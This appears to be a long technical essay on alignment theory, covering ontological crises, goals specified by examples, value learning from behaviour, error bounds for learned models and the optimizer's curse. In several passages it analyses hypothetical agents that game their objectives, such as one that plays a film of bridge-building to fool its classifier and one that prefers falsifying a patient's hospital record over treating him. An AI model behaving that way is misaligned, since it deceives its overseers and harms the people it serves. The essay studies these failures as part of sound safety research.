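In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for the maps by starting from random values, improving them in small steps, and keeping the best of ten runs. In the table, the goal of standing at the right end is de Blanc's. The last column applies his map to a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

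| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as de Blanc thinks it should, but this is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. The translation is rough in the middle of the corridor. If the agent moves right from the second new square, the new model predicts with certainty that it will land on the third. Translating through the old model gives the third square a probability of only 0.28 and the fourth about 0.72. With the goal in the last column, the middle square gets a utility of about a half, although the programmers never decided that standing there was half as good as reaching the goal.

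Translation can preserve the right utilities when an agent switches between models that more data can't distinguish. Suppose an agent has the right utilities in a model with the hidden variable r, and later adopts the observationally equivalent model with its opposite, n. If φ and ψ pair each state in which n is true with the corresponding state in which r is false, every term in the quantity is zero. De Blanc's method would therefore choose this pairing, and the agent would go on matching r. But this requires a first model that the designers understood, which Hibbard's agent doesn't have.

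De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models with the same actions and observations, and it requires too much computation for large ones. He leaves open how to handle new sensors, time steps of a different length and continuous quantities. The method always returns a map, even if nothing in the new model corresponds to the old goal. The only sign of such a failure is a higher minimum, and de Blanc sets no level at which the agent should give up.

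### An agent that wants diamonds

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, which avoids the difficulty of describing complicated human values. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The problem is also simpler because the agent has unlimited computing power and meets no other agents like itself.

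Even this goal is hard to state if the designers don't know what the world is made of. Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification* describes an agent that considers only models from the physics of about 1900, in which atoms have no inner parts. In our universe atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so none of the agent's models is true, but one might still predict well. It might, for example, contain a huge machine built of classical atoms that calculates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The model's carbon atoms would be parts of the machine, and real diamonds would appear only as numbers in its memory, where the utility function doesn't count them.

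Designers who know nuclear physics can write a better definition. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. Utility is the total time that all such atoms spend bonded to exactly four others, measured in each atom's own reference frame. About one carbon atom in a hundred has seven neutrons instead of six and is slightly heavier. The new definition counts it as carbon too, which settles a question nobody could have asked in 1900. The choice is obvious to a chemist because the number of protons determines how an atom bonds, but an agent whose old definition relied on atomic weight would have two candidates for carbon and need a reason to choose between them.

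De Blanc's method does not apply here, because the models are neither small nor finite. The simplifications also leave out a difficulty that Nate Soares treats separately in a technical report. *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the two problems he considers. An agent has to use its observations to infer the universe that contains it and runs its computations, and it has to learn to achieve complex goals in that universe.

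*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is several problems, which differ in difficulty and need different methods, and that researchers have wrongly treated it as one. One group involves changes in a model's level of detail. The corridor example and the step from atoms to nuclei both belong to this group, because something in the finer model still corresponds to the old object.

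### Goals given by examples

Designers who can't define a goal may still recognise examples of it, which they can give to the agent. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) compares three ways a bridge-building agent could use such examples.

The simplest method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on images from the agent's camera, labeled by whether someone is building a bridge. The agent can satisfy such a classifier by playing a film of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add examples of a television in front of the camera, labeled as failures. But they would have to think of every such trick in advance, because the agent keeps learning after the classifier is fixed.

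Demski's second approach, model-utility learning, resembles Hibbard's proposal. The agent learns a model purely to predict, and the classifier works on states of the model instead of camera images. Even a trick that was not among the examples should now fail, because no bridge is built in the model. When a change of model causes an ontological crisis, the agent can keep the original examples and learn a new classifier that sorts them correctly in the new ontology. Unlike de Blanc's method, this needs no map between the old states and the new.

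A good model of the world includes the people who labelled the examples of bridge-building, along with their labels. The goal "situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system" therefore fits the data at least as well as "bridge-building" does. More examples can't rule out the goal based on labels, because an example that did so would have to be labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

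Any mistakes in the labels make the wrong goal fit better. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get 10 wrong. A program that identifies real bridge-building needs about 78 extra bits to list the 10 exceptions, but a program that predicts what people labelled doesn't. A preference like Hibbard's for short programs therefore selects the wrong goal, unless describing what people labelled takes at least 78 bits more than describing real bridge-building.

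In the third approach, people judge both the examples and the agent's hypotheses about the goal. The agent might ask them to classify invented cases, such as a bridge in a world with no people to label it, which would separate the two goals. This approach also requires the agent to explain its learned model in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem of its own. A commenter on the article suggests that better ways of representing reference might make model-utility learning work without this kind of feedback. Demski shares the intuition but thinks the feedback itself has to change.

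### Values that refer to people's own models

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) considers where the designers' description comes from. He represents a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world in which most variables are hidden. People never observe trees, cars or other people's happiness directly, but infer them from what they see and hear. A person's utility is a function of the true values of these hidden variables, rather than the person's estimates of them. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out whether they are.

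An AI system meant to help this person has a different model from theirs. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in the system's model corresponds to the hidden variables in the person's model, and what "corresponds" means. A system with a very different model could still identify trees, because they share a pattern that helps anyone predict them. Some variables may correspond to nothing, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts.

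If the system uses the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes and predicts badly, but if it uses its own, the variables the person values may not be defined. Improving the system's model doesn't help, because the mistakes are in the person's model, which the designers can't choose. They also can't directly apply a translation like de Blanc's, because nobody can read off the states of a person's mental model.

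Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, replies that the ghost example is weaker than it looks. People have some idea of how they would change their minds if they learned that there were no ghosts, and a system that understood this could act on it. The problem returns if a person doesn't trust that reaction. For example, someone's reasons for being honest and diligent might all refer to the ghosts of ancestors. On learning that ghosts don't exist, this person might keep the old values without the old reasons, drop every value that depended on ghosts, or try to sort the good values from the bad. A system can't settle this by predicting the person's reaction, because the person would want to think about it first.

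Demski's other example is depression, which people commonly treat as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists regard it as a set of problems that reinforce one another. A system with a detailed model of those problems might have no variable for depression, yet people still want it cured. Wentworth would look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the system should then fail safely instead of using the least bad one. He proposes that the system use models that people have reason to believe track what they care about. A patient can trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of depression above her own without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. This approach doesn't need matching variables, but the trust has to be well founded, and a system that learned only to win people's trust would be deceiving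 them.

### Asking modelled people to rate futures

Hibbard's agent serves human values by asking the people in its model, in ordinary language, to rate possible futures, so it doesn't need to find a variable in the model that matches well-being. Hibbard prefers this to written rules because people describe their own values badly. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women, and researchers secretly handed some of them the photograph they had rejected. Many of those men happily explained why they preferred it.

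To rate a possible future, the agent connects two points in its model. One is the present, where the modelled person d is, and the other is the end of a future hidden history z′. Let z₀ be the hidden history up to the present, and let z″ be any continuation of z₀ in which d explores a simulation of z′ and answers within a time limit. If w(z″) is the answer, a number between 0 and 1, then d's rating of the future is

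u_d(z′) = [Σ over z″ of P(z″ | z₀, q) · w(z″)] / [Σ over z″ of P(z″ | z₀, q)]

The denominator corrects for conversations that end without an answer. Suppose the model gives probability 0.5 to an answer of 0.8, probability 0.3 to an answer of 0.4, and probability 0.2 to no answer in time. The numerator is then 0.52, the denominator is 0.8, and the rating is 0.65.

The agent combines the ratings of everyone in a set D, which initially contains the people alive when it starts to act:

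u(z′) = (1/|D|) · Σ over d in D of f(u_d(z′))

The function f rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones, so the agent gains more by helping people who are badly off. With f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, for example, raising a rating from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.24 to the sum, while raising one from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.12. Hibbard also considers maximising the lowest rating, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. He rejects it partly because one person whom nothing could please would leave the agent with almost nothing to aim for. Finally, the agent averages over the hidden histories that fit the interaction history, as with any model-based utility function.

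This removes much of the matching problem. During the learning period, a separate program talks with each person, so the agent can identify John Smith by the channel he speaks through. Hibbard stresses that nobody has to understand how the model represents human behaviour. If John Smith values his health, his ratings should show it, and no one has to find the variable for it. Parents or guardians can answer for small children.

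The ratings still depend on what people notice. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds, some with a genocide in a distant country. People rank a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but otherwise they overlook the killing. The system may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. In Hibbard's design, the modelled people steer the simulation themselves, which is better than a fixed set of pictures, and he expects people in aggregate to give low ratings to the catastrophes they see. But they have limited time and may not know where to look. They may also lack the concepts to understand futures unlike anything people have experienced.

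### Good predictions from a wrong model of people

Hibbard's procedure also needs an accurate model of how people answer. In a related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers people's values from what they do. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a wrong assumption about how people choose can lead such a system to infer the wrong values even if it predicts behaviour well.

In the main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the system has to infer the reward she places on finishing. One version of the system assumes that she chooses rationally apart from random slips. A rational person would do the task at once or never, so after six days of delay this version assigns a very high probability to the reward being less than 1 unit. When she finally does the task,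 it treats the whole sequence as mostly random, and its estimate of the reward returns to little more than its starting value. Another version allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate effort, as many procrastinators do. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

A model can be wrong about what a person wants and still predict most of their behavior. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring jobs predicts correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal but gets some details wrong may predict less accurately. The first model's mistake becomes serious when a shortcut to the goal appears, because that model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring job.

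Hibbard's agent collects ratings instead of inferring goals from actions, so it doesn't need the assumption that misled the system about Alice. If the history contains many ratings, the agent will choose a model that predicts them well over one that predicts them badly. But it chooses its model by how well it explains the whole history, and ratings may be a tiny part of it. The history also contains no ratings of futures that nobody has imagined, and the agent needs such ratings when it considers an unusual plan.

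Hibbard's defence is that an agent more capable than people will learn to predict their judgements, much as long-married couples can finish each other's sentences. He adds that translation programs became more accurate when they learned from large amounts of text instead of following linguists' rules. This is a good reason to expect better predictions for familiar questions, but it gives less support for unfamiliar ones. Hibbard states that his argument assumes the agent is accurate.

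Even a theory that perfectly predicts a person's behaviour might be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked, perhaps because he denies the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across many imagined situations. Yet most people would say that he is addicted, and that an assistant shouldn't keep offering him cigarettes. Asking Bob to rate possible futures might not help, because if he denies the risks, he could sincerely give a high rating to one full of cigarettes.

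One possible reply is that real behaviour contains more clues than these examples do. A person who works towards a goal does the boring job differently from one who enjoys it, so the right theory should predict the details of their behaviour better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but unsafe to rely on. They point out that in language modelling, programs that ignored grammatical structure had predicted text better than programs built around it. They suggest giving more weight to the predictions that bear most closely on a person's goals. They also discuss using the choices people make after careful thought, advice or a trial period, since these may better reflect people's values. This second idea would help with Bob if reflection changed his mind, but computing such choices safely is still an open problem.

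Much of what people value also never shows in their behaviour. Wentworth notes that a person may value the happiness of strangers their choices never affect. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest of people's values from a limited sample the value generalisation problem, and looks for a solution in how human values are structured.

Demski discusses a result by Stuart Armstrong that limits what a system can learn from behaviour without further assumptions. Many combinations of goals and ways of choosing produce the same actions. Even a system that prefers simple explanations may learn the opposite of what a person wants, together with a theory that the person always chooses badly. Armstrong proposes giving the system information about people beyond their behaviour. People often judge correctly what others want, so they must already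 make suitable assumptions, and designers could try to build these into the system. The system would still have to express the resulting values in its own ontology.

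## How errors in the model become errors in utility and value

Wrong probabilities in an agent's model and matching errors both distort the utility the agent computes. More experience can correct the probabilities but not the match, so it is worth calculating how much each contributes to the distortion.

### Two parts of the error at one moment

Suppose each hidden history z in the learned model represents a world state m(z). Let U(x) be the ideal utility of world state x, and let p(x) be the probability that a perfect model would assign to x given the interaction history h. The learned model assigns x the probability p̂(x), the sum of P(z | h, q) over every z with m(z) = x.

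With a perfect model and the ideal utility function, the agent would compute U(h), the average of U(x) weighted by p(x). It actually computes u(h), the average of u(h, z) weighted by P(z | h, q). Adding and subtracting the average of U(m(z)) under the learned model gives

u(h) − U(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) · [u(h, z) − U(m(z))] + Σ over x of [p̂(x) − p(x)] · U(x)

The sum over z is the average matching error. The sum over x is the effect of the inference error, which is the difference between the learned and the correct probabilities of world states.

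The effect of the inference error is at most the total variation distance between p and p̂. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of states, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences for single states. Replacing p with p̂ moves that much probability from some states to others. At worst, all of it moves from states with utility 0 to states with utility 1, or the reverse, which changes expected utility by the full distance.

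Take the agent that scores John Smith's hospital record instead of his health. The table compares three models of the same situation:

| | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model | Correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, and listed as healthy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Ill, but listed as healthy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Ill, and listed as ill | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Computed utility | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
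| Ideal utility | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average matching error | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Effect of inference error | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Total error | +0.16 | 0 | +0.15 |

If the agent starts with the optimistic model and learns the correct probabilities, the inference effect of 0.10 disappears. The total error falls only from 0.16 to 0.15, though, because the agent now gives more weight to the state in which the record is wrong. If it starts with the pessimistic model, its errors happen to cancel, and learning raises the total from 0 to 0.15. Better prediction shrinks the inference effect but doesn't change the matching error of each state, and the average across states can rise or fall as the probabilities change.

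In the three-variable world, the model with n in place of r is an extreme case. A model state in which n is true stands for a world state in which r is false, and the model gives every such state the correct probability. The inference error is zero, so the agent's entire error of 1 is matching error.

The split depends on the choice of m. If m paired "n is true" with "r is true", the same total would appear as inference error, although no data could reduce it. The split is informative only if m pairs states that behave alike, as de Blanc's maps do. Even then, data can reduce the inference error only for things that leave some trace in the agent's observations, and the happiness of a friend who went missing ten years ago may leave none. If the model is coarse, each of its states stands for many world states, so U(m(z)) is an average over those states, and the equation still holds.

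### How the error accumulates over time

Errors at single moments add up in the value of a plan. The simulation lemma is the standard bound on their total effect. Lobel and Parr (2024) trace it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh on exploration in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Researchers usually state the lemma for an environment whose state the agent can see, but for an agent like Hibbard's, the interaction history can take the place of the state.

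Fix a policy, a rule that picks an action after every history. Let e_R be the largest error in utility at any one moment, with matching and inference errors combined. Let e_P be the largest total variation distance between the model's probabilities for the next observation and the correct ones. The value that the model gives to the policy then differs from the ideal value by at most

e_R / (1 − γ) + γ · e_P / (1 − γ)²

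The proof takes a few lines. Write V(h) for the ideal value of the policy after history h, V̂(h) for the value computed from the model, and a for the action that the policy picks. Both values satisfy the usual recursion of present utility plus discounted future value. Subtracting one recursion from the other gives

V̂(h) − V(h) = [u(h) − U(h)] + γ · Σ over o of P(o | ha, q) · [V̂(hao) − V(hao)] + γ · Σ over o of [P(o | ha, q) − P(o | ha)] · V(hao)

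Let δ be the largest gap between V̂ and V after any history. The difference in present utility is at most e_R, and the average gap one step later is at most δ. No value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the shift in probabilities can change the average future value by at most e_P/(1 − γ). Together these give

δ ≤ e_R + γ · δ + γ · e_P / (1 − γ)

Moving γ · δ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ yields the lemma.

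With γ = 0.99, an endless run of perfect steps has a value of 100. Suppose the utility is never wrong by more than 0.01. If e_P is 0.001, the bound on the error in value is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. If e_P is 0.01, the bound is 1 + 99 = 100, which is uninformative because two values can never differ by more than 100.

Errors in prediction can affect values more than errors in utility do. An error in utility affects one step at a time, and about a hundred steps matter when γ is 0.99. A wrong prediction can put the agent in the wrong situation for all the steps that follow, and the model can make this mistake at each of the hundred steps, which is why 1 − γ appears squared. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from this that reward error is "not severe" compared with model error. That is fair if the two errors are of similar size, but a matching error can be far larger than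 any error in prediction. Even with correct probabilities, the agent that watches the hospital record is wrong by 0.15. If this happens at every step, its values are off by 15, and those of the agent that matches n are off by 100.

The growth of error with the square of the run's length also depends on utility arriving at every step. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, study systems that predict how well a machine-learning program will perform before anyone runs it, where only the final score counts. They bound the error by the simulation error per stage times the number of stages, plus the error in evaluating the final state. The simulation part grows in proportion to the length of the run, up to a maximum of 1, the highest possible score.

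### How pessimistic the bound is

The classical proof overcounts. It allows the model to misplace a further e_P of probability at every step without limit, so the total eventually exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions. At least a fraction 1 − e_P of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − e_P)^t. With e_P = 0.01, at least 37% is left after a hundred steps, when the classical count has already reached zero. In the notation used here, their bound is

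1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − γ(1 − e_P))

For γ = 0.99 and e_R = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| e_P | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 991 | 90.9 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the new bound, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. In a version of their case, a plan gives John Smith a 1% chance of dying at each step, and each step he lives through has an ideal utility of 0.99. A model that leaves out the risk and rates each step at 1 gives the plan a value of 100, but the plan's ideal value is 49.7. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers from this that improvements have to come from what models learn to do, not from a sharper analysis of the same errors.

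The real error is often much smaller than either bound. Suppose the agent in the three-variable world estimates that s follows its rule with probability 0.98 instead of 0.99. Then e_P is 0.01, and the classical bound allows an error of 99. But with the delusion box off, the agent earns 1 at every step under either estimate, so the error in its value is zero.

The lemma also requires the model to be nearly right after every possible history, including those no sensible agent would produce. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version that counts the model's error only in situations covered by the policy that collected the data, and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the data-collecting one. This version is more realistic, but it gives the least assurance about unfamiliar plans.

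The agent doesn't follow a fixed policy, of course. It follows the one that looks best in its model. Let B be the bound for any single policy, let π* be the policy that is really best, and let π̂ be the one that is best in the model. The loss from following π̂ is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ is best in the model. Each of the others is at most B, so the agent loses at most 2B. In the example with e_P = 0.001, 2B is 21.8 by the classical lemma and 19.8 by Lobel and Parr's bound. Searching through many plans tends to enlarge the last bracket, since plans whose value the model overestimates are more likely to be chosen.

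### When only the ranking matters

One objection to this analysis is that an agent only compares values, so it doesn't need them to be accurate. If the best plan still ranks first, the agent will choose it even if its estimated value is wrong. People also plan with crude models of the world, and their plans usually work well enough.

The plan with the higher computed value is also the better plan if its lead is large enough. Suppose every computed value is within ε of the ideal value, and plan A leads plan B by more than 2ε in the model. A's ideal value is at least its computed value minus ε, and B's is at most its computed value plus ε, so A is still ahead. With a smaller lead, the agent may pick the worse plan, but it then loses at most 2ε. If ε is 9.9 on a scale of 100, the lead must exceed 19.8 to guarantee the right choice, so there is no guarantee for two plans with computed values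 of 80 and 70.

The agent may still rank those plans correctly, because only the difference between their errors matters. If it overrates every plan by 20, the order doesn't change. Prediction errors might be roughly equal across similar plans, but matching errors often differ. Suppose John Smith is ill, and treatment would cure him and update his record to say so with probability 0.9. Falsifying the record would succeed with probability 0.99 but leave him ill. The agent whose utility depends on the record correctly gives treatment a utility of 0.9, but gives falsification 0.99 when its ideal utility is 0. It therefore prefers falsification, even though it predicts the results of both plans perfectly.

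An agent with a model-based utility function uses the same model to predict outcomes and to calculate their utility, so one mistake can affect both. Random errors in prediction and planning seem to make an agent less competent without steering it towards any particular wrong goal, but prediction errors can also be systematic, and these may steer it towards one.

Lee and colleagues prove this with a small example. Running a program produces one bit that records success and ten irrelevant bits. Program 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its irrelevant bits is 1 with probability 0.1. Program 2 succeeds with probability 0.3, and each of its irrelevant bits is 1 with probability 0.9. A simple model has only one number per program, which it uses as the probability that any of the eleven bits is 1. The best-fitting numbers are about 0.16 for program 1 and 0.85 for program 2, so choosing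 by the model always selects program 2 and lowers the probability of success by 0.5. Fitting the same model to the success bit alone would lead to the correct choice.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measures how often a model is right when it ranks one action well above another. Its agents act in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks, and the paper compares the model's ranking of two actions with what happened after each. Early in training, among the pairs with the widest margins, the model ranked the successful action higher in 71–74% of cases in one version of the method and 78–82% in another. The ranking was less accurate when the agent had to look further ahead. If the model predicted that one of the actions would end the episode, its ranking was right for 95% of pairs. If both actions led to further steps, the ranking relied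 on a learned estimate of later success and was right for only 55% of pairs in the weaker version and 62% in the stronger.

These percentages don't measure how much value each mistake loses. Lee and colleagues describe a program that always scores 0.6 and a rival that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. An agent that picks the program more likely to score higher chooses the rival, even though the rival's average score is only about 0.31.

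### Models that are accurate only about value

If some errors don't affect decisions, an agent with limited memory might deliberately leave them in. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. They define a model as a pair (r, p), where r gives the reward for each transition and p the probabilities of the next state. To evaluate a policy π, a planner repeatedly applies the Bellman operator, which turns a function v of the state into another function:

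T_π v(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) over the actions a that π picks in s and the next states s′

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if their Bellman operators give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. For example, suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and every function in the set gives both rooms the same value. A model that always predicts the red room is wrong half the time, but it is value equivalent to the true environment.

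Each additional policy or function for which the model has to be right rules out some of these simplified models. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has a transition table with 39,600 free numbers. If the rewards are known and the model has to be right for four independent policies and ten independent functions, at most 36,000 of those numbers remain free. With a hundred independent functions, only the true model is left. Grimm and colleagues also prove that a search for the most probable model can miss a value-equivalent model even when the candidates include one.

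This supports the idea that a model can be wrong about much and still be good enough, but the reward must also match. A model-based utility function must itself compute the reward from the hidden states. The models with r and n are therefore not value equivalent, even though they make identical predictions.

Value equivalence could even do harm if the utility function is wrong. In the example of the agent that watches John Smith's record, the record may develop in the same way whether he is well or ill. Those two states then have the same value for the agent, and a value-equivalent model may merge them. If it does, the model no longer represents his health, so the designers can't correct the match later without making the agent relearn what it dropped. *VPFlow* (2026) extends value equivalence to planning towards a given goal, and treats two predicted states as equivalent if its value function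 assigns them the same value for that goal. This gives the model more freedom, but the value function alone determines which differences the model keeps.

An agent that has learned to pursue many goals is less likely to have a model that lacks something the designers turn out to care about. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) examines when an agent's values determine a unique model of its world. A single goal is generally not enough, because different models can produce the same values and best policies. With a sufficiently rich set of goals, and under certain conditions on the rewards, only one model fits. In experiments, the paper's algorithm recovers accurate models from trained agents even with very few goals.

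### Accurate models that lead to bad decisions

Most learned models are trained to predict accurately, but a planner then uses them to choose actions that earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this difference objective mismatch. They measured its effect on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged robot run. For 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 of the robot, they compared the likelihood each model assigned to recorded data with the reward a planner earned using that model. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to data from expert runs tended to lead to more reward, but there was no clear trend when the data came from the whole range of possible states.

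They also deliberately searched for a bad model. They started from a cart model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, then adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward while keeping the likelihood high. A small change to the predictions at a critical moment was enough to cut the reward to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. A model can therefore have a high likelihood and still lead to poor planning, though ordinary training may seldom find one this bad.

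Lambert and colleagues propose giving more weight to data near the best course of action. This helped when there was little data, but it requires knowing the best course in advance. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the policy together on a single objective, so that improving either raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey the remedies and sort them into a taxonomy in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable for an agent with one task, because its model can specialise in the situations the agent meets, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

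Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolate the effect in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the task. The other six describe distractions, such as a coloured light and a wandering object. Wang and colleagues used the same planner to evaluate 55 models, most of which were copies of the true rules with controlled amounts of noise added to the relevant or irrelevant numbers.

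The planner's success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with the total prediction error, but −0.84 with the error in the relevant numbers. A correlation of −1 would mean that every increase in error lowers success. The planner succeeded 97% of the time with one model and 37% with another, although their total errors were within 1% of each other. Small errors in the relevant numbers didn't reduce success until they were large enough to put the agent or the key in the wrong square, which fits the argument about leads.

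The planner in this experiment always used the true reward and the true values of the squares, so all the errors were errors of prediction. The experiment's designers also knew which numbers mattered. When Wang and colleagues instead tried to estimate the relevant numbers from a learned model, they reported a negative result. What was relevant also changed with the task. In a second task, the light showed which of two goals was safe, so errors about the light that had been harmless became dangerous. An agent that has matched the specification to the wrong variable would also misjudge what is relevant, and might put its effort into modeling John Smith's record accurately.

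Giving more weight to the important data can't help if the data contain no example of the important event. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a world model written as a program that agreed with the real environment to within 10⁻⁹ in every case its test covered. The program lacked a rule that applied only outside those cases, and a planner using the program gained almost none of the available reward. The paper recommends testing the model in different situations instead of changing how it learns from the same data. The model that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is similar, since it could be right about everything the agent has seen so far.

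Lee and colleagues go further and remove the predicted outcome. Their system, ForeCritic, learns from 5,000 pairs of previously run programs and directly predicts which of two new programs will score higher. It was right for 79.4% of 12,438 test pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. It is clearly the better method for this purpose, but it learns from observed scores, and an agent whose utility depends on hidden states receives none. If the designers supplied such a score, the agent would again have an observed signal to tamper with.

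## Why choosing the best-looking plan makes the errors worse

An agent that chooses the plan with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that plan, even if its estimates are right on average, because overestimated plans are more likely to be chosen.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it can affect any analysis that ranks options by estimated value. Let μ_i be the true value of plan i, and V_i the agent's estimate, whose error averages zero. Let b be the plan with the highest true value and c the plan the agent chooses. The agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, so V_c is at least V_b. On average, V_b equals μ_b, which is at least μ_c. So V_c is on average at least as high as μ_c, and higher unless the estimates leave no doubt about which plan is best.

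### How large the overestimate is

Suppose n plans are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The agent then overrates its choice by the average of the largest of n such errors. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral, which for the largest error comes to

σ · n · ∫ x · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The result is 1.54σ for 10 plans, 2.51σ for 100 and 3.24σ for 1,000. It grows slowly after that, and is only about 6.45σ for ten billion, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

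In this example the agent is disappointed but loses nothing, because every plan was equally good. If the plans differ in true value, the overestimate is smaller, because the agent often picks the plan that is actually best. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with σ = 1. The average disappointment is 0.85 if the options are equal. If their true values are one unit apart, it falls to 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are two units apart, it falls to 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

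An agent uses the same model to evaluate all its plans, so the errors in its estimates are unlikely to be independent. If the plans are equally good and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overestimate for the chosen plan is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because an error shared by all plans doesn't change their ranking. With a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate for 1,000 plans falls from 3.24σ to 1.62σ.

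The agent loses value if it is less certain about some plans than about others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong essay, illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, those labels ranged from 36 to 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50. The agent's most unusual plans are like the nine boxes, because its model has little data about them.

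### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior expectation. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and the errors are normal too, the corrected estimate is

m + [s² / (s² + σ²)] · (V − m)

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the mean, and it pulls noisier estimates further. For the boxes, suppose the chooser expects 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The dice noise has a standard deviation of about 8.2, so the fraction in brackets is about 0.27. The label of 60 shrinks to 49.1, while the exact label of 50 stays the same, so the chooser now takes the right box.

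Picking the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the bias back. A corrected estimate of 49.1 is the average content of all the boxes that could carry that label, so it already allows for the luck that made the label high. This works only if the chooser has the right values of m, s and σ. A chooser who thinks the noise has a standard deviation of 4 shrinks the label of 60 only to 54.1, and is fairly confident in picking the wrong box.

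Other commenters on the essay point out that the correction often doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the same prior applies to every plan, shrinkage lowers the estimates without changing their order.

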